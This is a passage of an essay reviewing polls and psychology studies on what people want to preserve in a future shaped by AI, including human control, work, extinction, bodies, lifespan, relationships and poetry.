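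People elsewhere seem to agree, though by a smaller margin. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* presented 1,041 people in 64 countries with two societies in which AI handles most tasks. In one, everybody has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everybody has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central to life. Of the respondents, 52% chose the society with guaranteed jobs and 39% chose the one with guaranteed income. Jobs led in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, while North Americans were closer to an even split, at 47% to 41%.

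Although 67% of respondents thought their current job made a meaningful contribution to the world, only 27% said it met their own definition of a good job, so they weren't defending the jobs they have. Those who preferred jobs explained their choice in terms of identity, purpose and the company of other people. Those who preferred the income also wanted meaning, and thought they could find it without having to work to survive. The disagreement is therefore largely about where meaning comes from, and many of the 52% might accept a future without jobs if it supplied purpose and company in other ways.

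### Control

The majorities for human control are larger than those for work. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers decisions that companies and officials already make, such as hiring, loans and parole. Fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, even though 72% have used at least one major AI tool.

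Wanting an off switch is a much weaker demand than wanting humans to make all the major decisions. Someone could be happy for an AI to run the economy as long as people could turn it off if things went wrong. This may be why 86% of another firm's respondents want the switch and only 68% of Blue Rose's want humans to make all the major decisions, although the two firms surveyed different samples.

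Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) has the most lopsided result and is also the easiest to criticise. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and commissioned the poll to test the principles of a declaration it supports. Pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two statements. In Statement A, AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, and companies answer for the harm they do. In Statement B, progress is fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Statement A got 80% and Statement B got 10%. A voter who cared only about protecting children would have picked A, so the 80% doesn't measure how many people want human control. ITIF's complaint about false choices applies more to this question than to anything Teslo reports from Blue Rose. A narrower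 pair of statements in the same poll is more informative. Given that choice, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate, and 11% preferred to give it more independence for the sake of speed and scale.

None of these American questions separates a wish to be in charge from a belief that AI would make mistakes. A later survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, comes closer because it asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans do. Even so, 66% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 71% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one of the most widely accepted explanations, that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

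This is the best evidence that many people want human control for its own sake, even if a machine would be more competent. It isn't conclusive, because respondents may not have accepted the premise, and it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to be "accurate" about a law, since people disagree about what laws are for.

The same participants had little enthusiasm for human rulers. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 8.4% chose a human deciding on their behalf, and 3.7% chose an AI doing so. About half wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Another Collective Intelligence Project report, *How the World Lives with AI*, found that 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. When people say they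 want humans in charge, they may mostly mean that they want a say themselves, which a future run by a small group of humans wouldn't give them.

### Legal rights for AI

In June 2026 the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights asked registered voters whether AI should always be a tool controlled by humans or whether advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% said AI should always be a tool, 11% supported eventual eligibility and 12% were unsure. Support for eligibility was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans, and higher among people aged 18 to 29 (21%) and Black respondents (24%).

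The pollsters here combined the question of whether humans should control AI with the separate question of whether AI should have any rights. Children, for example, have rights even though their parents have authority over them. Many people might want to keep AI under human control and also forbid its owners to torture it, if it could suffer, but the poll gave them no way to say so.

Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has asked more detailed questions in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, where *sentient* means able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The latest wave with published results dates from November and December 2024, although *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another in 2025. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of a nationally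 representative sample of 1,099 adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI in the 2024 wave, compared with 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023.

Support for the ban doesn't necessarily show that people want a human future, because they could support it for opposite reasons. Some may fear sentient machines, while others may worry about how the machines would be treated. YouGov's *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well?* cites the writer Ted Chiang, who thinks we shouldn't create a sentient machine because we would make it suffer enormously. In that poll, 53% of Britons said humans would have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat a human-like AI well.

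The older AIMS waves suggest that concern for AI is fairly common in the United States too. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them, while 63% wanted a ban on AI smarter than humans. It also found 69% support for a ban on sentient AI, but the institute's later report gives 62% for 2023, so the apparent rise to 66% in 2024 may not be real.

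Support for legal rights was 38% in AIMS but only 11% in the Center Square poll. The main reason is probably that the AIMS question was about sentient AIs, whereas the Center Square question was about advanced AI. AIMS percentages also leave out people who had no opinion, which raises them somewhat. In 2024, only 17% of the AIMS sample believed that sentient AIs already existed and 35% believed they were possible, with 40% unsure. Most people who reject rights for AI are therefore probably thinking of a machine that feels nothing, so their answer is weak evidence of how they would treat one that did feel.

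### Human extinction

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But people could fear extinction for different reasons. They might care mainly about those who would die, or about the people who would never be born.

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to separate these reasons, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned a version of it into a series of studies with 2,507 participants in total. They described three outcomes:

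- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Most participants ranked A as best and C as worst. They could still disagree about which difference is greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. With today's population, B would kill about 6.6 billion people and C another 1.7 billion, so anyone who counts deaths will find the step from A to B much worse. Anyone who cares mostly about the long future will find the step from B to C worse, because humanity can recover from B but not from C. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give the latter answer as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. Parfit gave that answer himself and expected most people to disagree.

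They did disagree, at least at first. In the control condition, where participants read only the three outcomes, 23% of the British public and 19% of the American public found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants read altered versions:

- *Zebras.* The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. Schubert and colleagues expected people to feel less for the victims and so to think more about the species.
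- *Sterilisation.* The catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- *Reminder.* The outcomes are the same as in the control condition, but the text asks people to consider the long-term consequences and points out that humanity could have a long future if it survives.
- *Utopia.* If humanity survives, even after losing 80% of its people, it goes on for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness.

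The percentages who found extinction uniquely bad were as follows.

| Condition | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the two public samples, every increase over the control condition was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation among Americans, which narrowly missed significance. The students and the existential-risk group saw only the control and utopia versions. The existential-risk group had only 71 members, all of whom had named existential risk as their most important cause, so their answers mainly confirm that the question measures what it should.

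These percentages leave out the many people who didn't rank A as best and C as worst, including a third of the students in the control condition, because Schubert and colleagues didn't ask them the follow-up question. If we count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures become 19% for the control and 67% for utopia, which is still a very large effect. In a preliminary American study of 183 people, 22% did not call human extinction bad at all.

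Most people care about humanity's long-term future once someone draws their attention to it, and they care much more if they expect that future to be good. They also seem willing to accept a future quite unlike the present. Participants thought it would be terrible to lose a world where nobody is ever sad, a feature it shares with Huxley's World State. But Schubert and colleagues didn't mention the World State's other features, such as the drug soma or babies grown in bottles, so each participant could imagine the utopia they preferred.

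The utopia condition describes extinction as also meaning that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", but the reminder condition does not. Part of the jump from 50% to 77% in Britain might therefore come from the loss of culture rather than the loss of a happy future. Participants were also judging the end of human survival and the end of human culture together, because the wording rules out a successor civilisation that reads Shakespeare after the last human has died.

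Later work suggests that people value survival itself, beyond the happiness of the people who survive. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, asked people to compare a humanity of 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with one of 1 billion at a time lasting 300 years. Both add up to 300 billion years of human life, and the researchers also held total happiness equal. People preferred the smaller humanity that lasted longer, whereas someone who cared only about welfare would have been indifferent.

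In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it now gets, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority. Arguments did little to change how people ranked extinction against other issues, which is surprising given the large shifts that Schubert and colleagues produced with a few sentences. But the two papers measure different things, and a person can come to see extinction as a much greater loss while still wanting the government to spend its money on hospitals.

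Two studies of attitudes to extinction reveal little about what people would think if humanity died out and something else carried on. Schubert and colleagues describe no condition in which successors take humanity's place. Coleman and colleagues' main findings don't concern replacement either. They introduce extinction to participants as the end of humanity's achievements, culture and future potential, all of which a good successor might preserve.

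The sterilisation condition is the closest to the Descendants scenario, because it ends humanity without killing anyone, much as the AIs do. Even in that condition, fewer than half of the participants found the complete end of humanity uniquely bad. But they were imagining an empty planet, and adding successors could make the outcome seem better, because someone would remember us, or worse, because it would feel like a conquest. To find out, researchers would need to add a fourth outcome in which humans gradually stop having children and flourishing artificial minds inherit the Earth.

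*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked about the replacement of humans in an online questionnaire open to anyone. It offered the twelve scenarios from Tegmark's book, including "Descendants" and a "libertarian utopia" that the Future of Life Institute describes as humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences living together in peace thanks to property rights. By August 2017, 14,866 people had answered. The questions were almost exactly the right ones for this topic, but people who seek out a survey about superintelligence are unlikely to resemble the public, so the results can't show what most people want.

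### Which of the four things do the questions measure?

Sorted by whether a question concerns human survival, control, way of life or values, the evidence is very uneven.

| Source | Question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose, reported by Teslo | Should humans make all major decisions? Would an AI-run world be acceptable? | Control |
| AI Policy Institute | Should powerful AI have an off switch? | Control |
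| Rutgers | May AI make the final call unsupervised? | Control |
| Collective Intelligence Project | May AI decide the rules if it is more accurate? | Control |
| Future of Life Institute | Should AI stay under human control? | Control |
| The Center Square | Is AI always a tool, or eventually a holder of rights? | Control, mixed with moral status |
| Blue Rose, reported by Teslo and Ramamurti | Would a world without work be good? | Way of life (work) |
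| Collective Intelligence Project | Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income? | Way of life (work) |
| Schubert and colleagues | Is extinction uniquely bad? | Survival, mixed with culture in the utopia condition |
| Coleman and colleagues | How important is it to prevent extinction? | Survival |

The AIMS questions about bans and rights don't belong in any of the rows, because a world could keep or lose all four things whether or not it gave sentient AIs legal rights.

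Most of the polls are about control, and those about the way of life are mostly about work. Work is an odd choice, since many visions of a good human future, from the Garden of Eden onwards, have included very little of it. The Future of Life Institute's poll has two questions about relationships. In one, 72% agreed that AI should not supplant the relationships that give life meaning. This is easy to agree with, though, because the question doesn't include anything that people would have to give up. In the other, respondents chose between two positions. Of these, 73% said that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection, while 15% would let AI serve as a tutor, coach or companion to anyone who wants one. This question does include a trade-off, but it mixes the value of relationships with the protection of children. Surveys about particular traits,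 such as ageing or having a body, are more useful on this point.

None of the questions measures support for human values separately from support for human control. 59% of Americans reject a world run by superintelligent AI, but we can't tell how many would change their minds if the AI shared their values exactly. Some would presumably still object, like the respondents who wouldn't let even a more accurate AI make the rules. Others may want human control only because they see no other way to protect what matters to them, and for them a trustworthy enough AI would make it unnecessary.

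Another problem is that few people answering these polls will be picturing the year 3000. A 40-year-old who hears about a world without work is likely to think of next year's mortgage, and one who hears about an AI-run world probably imagines living in it. The polls may therefore be better evidence of the transition people want for themselves and their children than of the long-term future they want.

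### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, but it deals with awareness of AI, concern or excitement about its use, and trust in governments to regulate it. People in Kenya and Japan could be equally worried about AI and still want quite different futures. On extinction, there is little non-American evidence beyond the British samples of Schubert and colleagues and the Chinese participants of Coleman and colleagues. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a proposal for a study of public views on extinction, calls the existing literature "scanty".

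The Collective Intelligence Project has asked people in the most countries about the futures they want, but it warns that its surveys are not nationally representative. About two-thirds of participants are under 35, and all have reliable internet access. The project recruited them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. This probably matters, because when Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific as well as to their representative sample, the answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for a ban on sentient AI was nine points lower on Prolific. Adjusting for age, politics and experience with AI didn't remove the differences. Schubert and colleagues also recruited their British sample on Prolific, but this is less of a worry because they compared people within that sample who had read different texts.

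The limited international evidence suggests that countries may agree on conclusions more than on reasons. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey about work, one participant wrote that a guaranteed income would lead to dullness, boredom and violence. In Western Asia, 74% of participants agreed, compared with only 10% of Buddhist participants. Countries may differ even in their conclusions about human control. One survey mentioned by the Election Law Blog found that 75% of people in China supported replacing members of parliament with AI, while 60% of Americans opposed it. Chinese respondents may trust AI more or value parliaments less, and a single question isn't enough to separate these explanations. But if the result is even roughly right, the large American majorities for human control may partly reflect American politics.

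## Which human traits do people most want to keep?

Polls about control and work can't show whether people want to keep their bodies, families or poems. Psychologists have studied some of these separately, usually by offering people changes and recording which ones they refuse. The refusals are easier to interpret once we know what people mean by "human", because they seem to use the word in two ways that are somewhat at odds.

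### Two ideas of what is human

The psychologist Nick Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, describes two senses in which a trait can be human. A trait is *uniquely human* if it separates us from other animals. It is part of *human nature* if it is typical of people or fundamental to them, whether or not animals share it. Wings, for example, are central to being a bird, though other animals have them too.

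Haslam and his colleagues asked participants in three studies to rate how uniquely human various personality traits are and how much each is part of human nature. In every study the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related, which suggests that people don't have a single idea of humanness.

Participants tended to rate traits such as "analytical", "artistic", "conservative" and "absentminded" as uniquely human. Haslam sums up this side of humanness as reason, self-control, refinement and moral sensibility. The human-nature traits were warmer and livelier, such as "curious", "emotional", "passionate" and "sociable". Participants thought that human-nature traits appear early in life, exist in every culture and are deeply rooted in a person. They thought that uniquely human traits are acquired later and vary more from person to person.

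Some traits belong to both groups and some to neither. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, a short account by the researchers themselves, has an example of each combination:

| | Part of human nature | Not part of human nature |
|---|---|---|
| **Unique to humans** | Imagination | Politeness |
| **Shared with animals** | Curiosity | Timidity |

People liken somebody to an animal when they think that person lacks uniquely human traits, such as reason and self-control, and to a machine when they think the person lacks human-nature traits, such as warmth and emotion. Haslam and a colleague, Loughnan, tested this with an association task about two groups that people don't usually think of as dehumanised. Participants linked artists with human-nature traits and animals, and businesspeople with uniquely human traits and automata.

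An AI can therefore rate high on one standard of humanness and low on the other. A digital mind that reasons carefully and never loses its temper has many of the traits that distinguish humans from chimpanzees, but people may still find it inhuman because it seems cold. Most people who worry that a future of digital minds would be inhuman are probably thinking of the traits that distinguish humans from machines.

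The philosophical debate over enhancement shows the same split. Wilson and Haslam (2009), in *Is the future more or less human?*, argue that advocates and opponents of modifying human nature use different conceptions of humanness, and that each side's verdict is consistent with its own conception. Advocates think modification makes us more human because it takes us further from the animals, and they don't see humanness as a fixed essence that a change could damage. Haslam's model suggests that opponents are worried about human nature in the sense of something deep, shared and inborn, which technology might replace with something more machine-like. If so, transhumanists who promise sharper reasoning and better self-control are offering to improve traits that bioconservatives weren't afraid of losing.

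These findings don't show which traits people want to keep. Haslam's participants counted some undesirable traits, such as anxiety and moodiness, as part of human nature, and few people would miss those. To find out which traits people would keep, researchers have to offer to change them.

### The traits people refuse to improve

In four studies reported in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people how willing they would be to take drugs that improved their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. They compared the answers with how fundamental to personal identity people considered each trait.

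Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists all nineteen traits in order of how fundamental people thought they were. Reflexes came lowest, followed by rote memory, wakefulness, and ability in foreign languages and maths. Next came episodic memory, concentration, musical ability, absent-mindedness and self-control, and then creativity, emotional recovery, relaxation, social comfort and motivation. The four most fundamental traits were mood, self-confidence, empathy and, at the top, kindness.

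Some of these positions are surprising. Episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own life, is sixth from the bottom, though many philosophers have treated it as what makes somebody the same person over time. Creativity is in the middle, and music ability is below it. The top of the list is almost entirely about feelings and other people, so it looks a lot like what Haslam calls human nature, while much of the bottom half is cognitive skill.

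Riis and colleagues found that people were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered more fundamental. They were more willing to take a pill for concentration than one for social comfort. *Improved Cores Unwanted*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists the extremes: few people wanted more empathy, self-confidence or self-control, while more wanted better rote memory and maths, and less need for sleep.

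The reason people gave most often for refusing an enhancement was authenticity, according to Mind Hacks. But when they considered which enhancements the government should ban, they thought mainly about fairness and competition. Riis and colleagues found a similar split: people's moral acceptance of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but didn't predict whether they would take it. So somebody who turns down the kindness pill may just want to stay who they are, and doesn't necessarily think the pill is wrong.

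The preference seems to depend partly on how a drug is described. Riis and colleagues also tested advertising taglines that presented a drug as either enhancing or enabling the fundamental self. The "enabling" taglines raised people's interest in changing a fundamental trait, and the preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. Perhaps people object only to becoming someone else, and don't think a drug that lets them be who they really are would do that. That view is coherent, but a company could describe almost any change of personality as the release of the true self. If one tagline is enough to overcome people's reluctance, that reluctance won't do much to protect the traits they consider fundamental.

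It is also easy to read too much into a refusal. A pill that made people kinder would not take their kindness away. What Riis and colleagues' participants declined was a change in how kind they were, and they may have thought they were kind enough already. (This can't be true of everyone. A commenter under Hanson's post admits to being well below average in kindness and empathy, and has no desire for more of either.)

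A later experiment gives this explanation some support. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) took the eight traits at each end of the list and described a fictional brain-stimulation device, Ceremode, that could improve any one of them without side effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, about half of the 894 participants rated how likely they would be to use it on themselves, and the rest rated how likely they would be to use it on other people. The researchers told participants to use the whole scale because the device was supposedly in short supply, so the ratings are better evidence of which traits people would prioritise than of how many people would want to use the device.

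Whether a trait was fundamental had opposite effects on people's willingness to alter it in themselves and in others. The regression figures imply that people were about 0.17 points less willing to alter a fundamental trait than a superficial one in themselves, and about 0.18 points more willing in others. Both differences are small, and they cancel out across the whole sample, so the average alone looks like a failure to replicate Riis and colleagues. Participants cared more than twice as much about whether the device was repairing an injured brain or enhancing a healthy one.

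People apparently prefer to keep their own kindness as it is but increase other people's, possibly because they think others are less kind. Haslam reports that undergraduates credited themselves with more human-nature traits than the average student, though this can't be true of all of them.

Work on personal identity supports the same conclusion as the list of nineteen traits. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes an online survey by Strohminger and Nichols that included a story about a brain transplant. They found that people see moral traits as the most important part of who somebody is, ahead of other mental faculties. Moral traits also matter most to a person's friends and family. On this view, a woman who became posthuman would still seem to be the same person if she could now do calculus effortlessly, but not if she had stopped caring about her children.

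### Bodies

The most direct evidence on whether people want to keep their bodies comes from the website Afterlives. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, by Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), describes the site, which they built because people had strong, fixed reactions to uploading and were reluctant to consider other points of view. It uses video clips to tell the stories of two fictional uploaded people. Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, lives as a lifelike avatar in a luxurious virtual world. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, wakes up in a machine body about ninety years after his brain scan, in an underwater facility that is the only place on Earth to have survived a meteor collision. The 128 participants spent an average of 71 minutes on the site and answered questions during the stories.

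Just over half of respondents said they would rather live in a physical form like Simon than as an avatar like Nathan. A substantial number said it would depend on what the form was, and the fewest chose life as an avatar. But most people didn't want a robot body either, so neither story offered what they wanted. Thornton and colleagues suggest that researchers ask about organic or hybrid bodies next.

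The clips could have influenced these answers, and the study had no control group to show by how much. Simon's grim surroundings may have put people off robot bodies, but the clips don't as easily explain why people disliked being avatars, because the avatar had by far the nicer life. Some participants' comments suggest that they didn't want to lose touch with the real world, however pleasant the simulated one was. Philosophers raise the same worry with the experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experience they like.

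Still, losing their bodies was not one of participants' main worries about uploading. They each chose the three most worrying features of uploading from a list, and Thornton and colleagues gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Mental abuse or torture got 95 points, a life without meaning got 71, and having no physical body got 36. The need for sensory input and output got 9, fewer than anything else. The absence of physical pain was the third most attractive feature of uploading, with 81 points, and freedom from physical limitations got 59. People seem to want a body if they can choose one, and to have mixed feelings about the kind they have now.

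They were more troubled by who the upload would be. Most were concerned that it would not truly be them, and most said that no longer being strictly human would bother them. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. Yet a majority thought the new existence would be worth living, usually as a new chapter rather than a continuation of the old life.

When Thornton and colleagues asked participants whether they would upload if their physical body were dying, 38% said yes and many were unsure. In an earlier online survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said yes. Thornton and colleagues interpret the difference as growing acceptance, but both groups were small, and only one had just spent more than an hour watching stories about uploading.

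Michael Laakasuo's research group has published two papers on who approves of uploading, both summarised by Thornton and colleagues. In the 2018 paper, familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. So did anxiety about death and, more surprisingly, condemnation of suicide. The uploading in these studies destroys the brain, so people who condemn suicide should be more likely to object to it if they see it as dying. Those who approved presumably saw it as a way of staying alive. In the 2021 paper, approval was associated with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. Both samples were unusually well educated.

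The link with science fiction could mean that people warm to uploading as they get used to the idea. It could equally mean that people who like such ideas read more science fiction, and a correlation can't show which explanation is right.

People also fear bodily changes other than uploading. Thornton and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans did not want a brain chip that would help them concentrate and process information. Concentration is near the bottom of the list of fundamental traits, so Riis and colleagues' evidence suggests people should be fairly comfortable with improving it. The method evidently matters as well as the trait, and someone who would take a pill might still refuse an implant in a healthy brain.

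### Growing old and dying

Whether people want to keep their present lifespan depends heavily on what pollsters offer them instead. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Only 38% said they would want such treatment themselves, and 56% said they wouldn't. Taken alone, this result suggests that most people are attached to the ordinary human lifespan.

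In early 2025 an amateur pollster used a commercial polling service to ask Americans about a much more generous offer: living forever in perfect health and youth, with the option to change their mind at any time. This time 66% said yes, 14% no and 20% were unsure. Telling respondents that overpopulation and inequality had been solved made hardly any difference.

The two questions were asked twelve years apart and differ in several ways, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise from 38% to 66% is due to the promise of health and how much to the option to end one's life. But if people were mainly attached to a life of normal length, living forever should have been less popular than living to 120. It's more likely that many of the people who refused 120 were imagining the poor health they had seen in people of 90.

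The Afterlives participants, who were thinking about life as an upload, explained why being able to end it matters. Of three options, 41% preferred an extension, a fixed term of extra life whose length they would decide. Over a third preferred to live forever, and around a quarter wanted neither. Many chose the extension for the control it gave them. They could say goodbye properly, finish what they had started, and then die when they had planned to. They feared that immortality would be boring or lonely, or that they would be stuck in a world they disliked, and one compared it to "serving a 'life sentence' indefinitely". Thornton and colleagues had not specified what immortality meant. One person who found it very appealing added that they would want to be able to end their life if they wished, so the two groups' preferences were probably closer than the percentages suggest.

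A minority want to keep death itself. Some of those who refused both options thought that God had decided how long they should live, and others thought that life has value because it ends. One was content with the natural cycle: "There is a charm in becoming compost." These people would lose something in a future without ageing, even if everybody were healthy and free to leave. Most of the others objected to decline or to being trapped.

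### Love

The clearest result from Afterlives is about other people. Thornton and colleagues asked participants to choose the three most appealing features of uploading, with the same points system as before:

| Feature of uploading | Points |
|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 |
| Increased happiness and well-being | 98 |
| No physical pain | 81 |
| Continuing to learn and develop | 75 |
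| New perspectives and experiences | 62 |
| Being able to enhance cognitive abilities | 32 |
| Instant communication with other uploads | 11 |

(Six features with between 13 and 59 points are not shown.) Loved ones also came first when participants said in their own words what would make life as an upload worth living. They most often mentioned staying connected to others, especially the people they loved, and continuing to have feelings. One participant wanted loved ones around, along with problems to solve, "some research, art". Instant communication with other uploads, a kind of closeness only digital minds could have, was the least popular feature.

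The winning item is about being there *for* loved ones, so participants were partly thinking of people who would need them, such as children or a widowed partner, and not just of their own loneliness. An artificial companion could make an uploaded person perfectly happy, but it would do nothing for the family that person had left behind.

Love differs from the other traits because it is attached to particular people. A person might accept a different body if it worked well, but nobody who wants to see their daughter again will accept a different daughter. So if existing people live on into a strange future, they will probably want to keep their particular relationships, and a world with plenty of love but without those relationships would not be enough.

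People might still accept an artificial partner or friend if it weren't replacing a human one. The Future of Life Institute's poll offers little evidence on this, and the Afterlives answers are inconclusive. One participant hoped to have "true to life familiar people around me, as avatars", which could mean the uploaded family or a good imitation of them.

A proper test would hold the quality of the company fixed. Researchers could describe two friends who were equally funny, loyal and available, and tell participants that one was human and the other was a digital mind. Those who still chose the human could then explain why. Some might want a human friend for its own sake. Others might doubt that the digital friend felt anything, and not want a long friendship with something that had no affection for them. If Seth is right that consciousness depends on life, their doubt would be justified.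 But it would not be an objection to a digital friend who did feel affection, so it wouldn't show that love has to be between humans.

### Poetry and other art

In *We’re Already at Risk of Ceding Our Humanity to AI*, the historian Surekha Davies (2025) argues that poets write because they want to and are changed by the effort, while readers want contact with another person. She thinks a colleague with a doctorate in Latin American literature misunderstood both groups when, in 2019, he approved of programmers teaching robots to write poetry "so that people won't have to". Davies reads a poem or listens to a jazz trio to connect with the people who made it, and follows living artists to find out what human beings are making now.

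A future could keep one of these and lose the other. Human poets could go on writing even if AI wrote better, just as people still run races though cars are faster. It is less certain that anyone would read them. That depends on whether most readers share Davies' interest in the author.

The philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the standard experiment on this, published as *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They showed ordinary readers poems by famous English-language poets alongside imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, a system now long out of date. The readers could not reliably tell them apart, and were rather more likely to think a human had written a poem when ChatGPT had. Other readers scored the imitations higher for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery think this was partly because the imitations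 were easier to understand. However, readers scored a poem lower when they were told an AI had written it.

Readers see the same words whether or not a poem is labelled, so a gap like this between blind and labelled ratings must come from what they believe about the author. One explanation, from Davies, is that people value a poem partly because a person meant it. A woman who has kept a love poem from her husband for years might discover that he got it from a chatbot. The poem would still be as good as she thought, but it would no longer be evidence that he had sat down and thought about her.

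A less flattering explanation is that readers use the label as a clue to quality. They expect a machine's poem to be shallow, so they read it carelessly and find what they expected, just as people enjoy a wine less if they think it was cheap. In that case the gap reflects a mistaken belief about AI poetry and should shrink as people learn how good such poems can be. But if readers care who the author is, the gap should persist even among those who admit the AI's poem is better. Porter and Machery's experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and both probably contribute to the gap.

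Even if readers care about the author, it is unclear how human the author must be. In 2024, an "AI" label meant a program that most people believed had no feelings. An uploaded poet, or a digital mind that had been through something like grief, might satisfy a reader who wants to know that somebody meant the words, but might not satisfy someone like Davies, who wants contact with people in particular. An experiment to tell these readers apart would need to label several kinds of author and describe what each had experienced.

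The ratings are also a poor guide to how much poetry matters to people, because readers in an experiment score the poems they are given and aren't asked whether they would mind a world without poetry. Creativity ranked only ninth of the nineteen traits in importance to identity, and music ability twelfth, which gives little support to those who put art at the centre of human life. But those rankings are about a talent for making art, and someone who can't play music might still be miserable in a future without it.

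### What people expect to lose

Americans expect AI to damage several of the traits that they seem most attached to. Elon University (2025), in *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*, reports a survey of 1,005 adults in July 2025. (The university is in North Carolina and has nothing to do with Musk.) The pollsters asked about the effect of AI on twelve human capacities over the following ten years. On all twelve, more people expected the effect to be mostly negative than mostly positive. The university highlights these six:

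| Capacity | More negative | More positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% | 46 |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 49% | 8% | 41 |
| Thinking deeply about complex subjects | 53% | 14% | 39 |
| Sense of individual agency | 49% | 11% | 38 |
| Self-identity, meaning and purpose | 42% | 9% | 33 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 17% | 26 |

These predictions don't show which traits people most want to keep. A person can expect a loss without minding it much. Most people who bought a pocket calculator probably guessed that their mental arithmetic would suffer, and they bought it anyway. Somebody might also value empathy above everything else and still give the most optimistic answer in the poll, because they are sure that no machine could affect it.

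The answers also concern a different kind of future. The pollsters asked what would happen to humans who use AI a great deal, not to posthumans or successors. These people would still have bodies and parents, and they might even be in charge. If the respondents are right, humans could survive and stay in control but still lose some of their human nature by accident within ten years.

Still, the two largest gaps are for social and emotional intelligence and for empathy and moral judgment, which are close to the traits people consider most fundamental to who they are. People may look hardest for threats to what they care about, or they may simply have noticed teenagers talking to chatbots. Respondents were less pessimistic when asked about "the essence of being human" as a whole: 41% expected roughly equal changes for better and worse, 25% expected mostly changes for the worse, and 9% expected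 mostly changes for the better.

### Ranking the traits

The best-supported answer is warmth and moral character, which includes kindness, empathy and the other traits at the top of Riis and colleagues' list. Several research teams using different methods have found that people treat these traits as central to who somebody is. But this evidence is limited, because researchers mostly offered people more of a trait and hardly ever asked whether they would accept less kindness in exchange for, say, another hundred years of life.

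Ties to particular people come next. The preference for keeping them was the strongest in the Afterlives study, and it appeared both in the points and in participants' own words. The evidence comes mainly from 128 people who had just watched stories about dying young, but a larger study seems unlikely to overturn the finding.

The evidence that people want human authors is harder to rank. Unlike most evidence on this subject, it comes from a proper experiment, which shows convincingly that a label changes what readers think of a poem. It is much weaker evidence that they want poetry to remain a human activity. A physical body ranks lower still, because the support for it comes from the same 128 people, who didn't much like the one alternative body they saw and were more worried about several other things.

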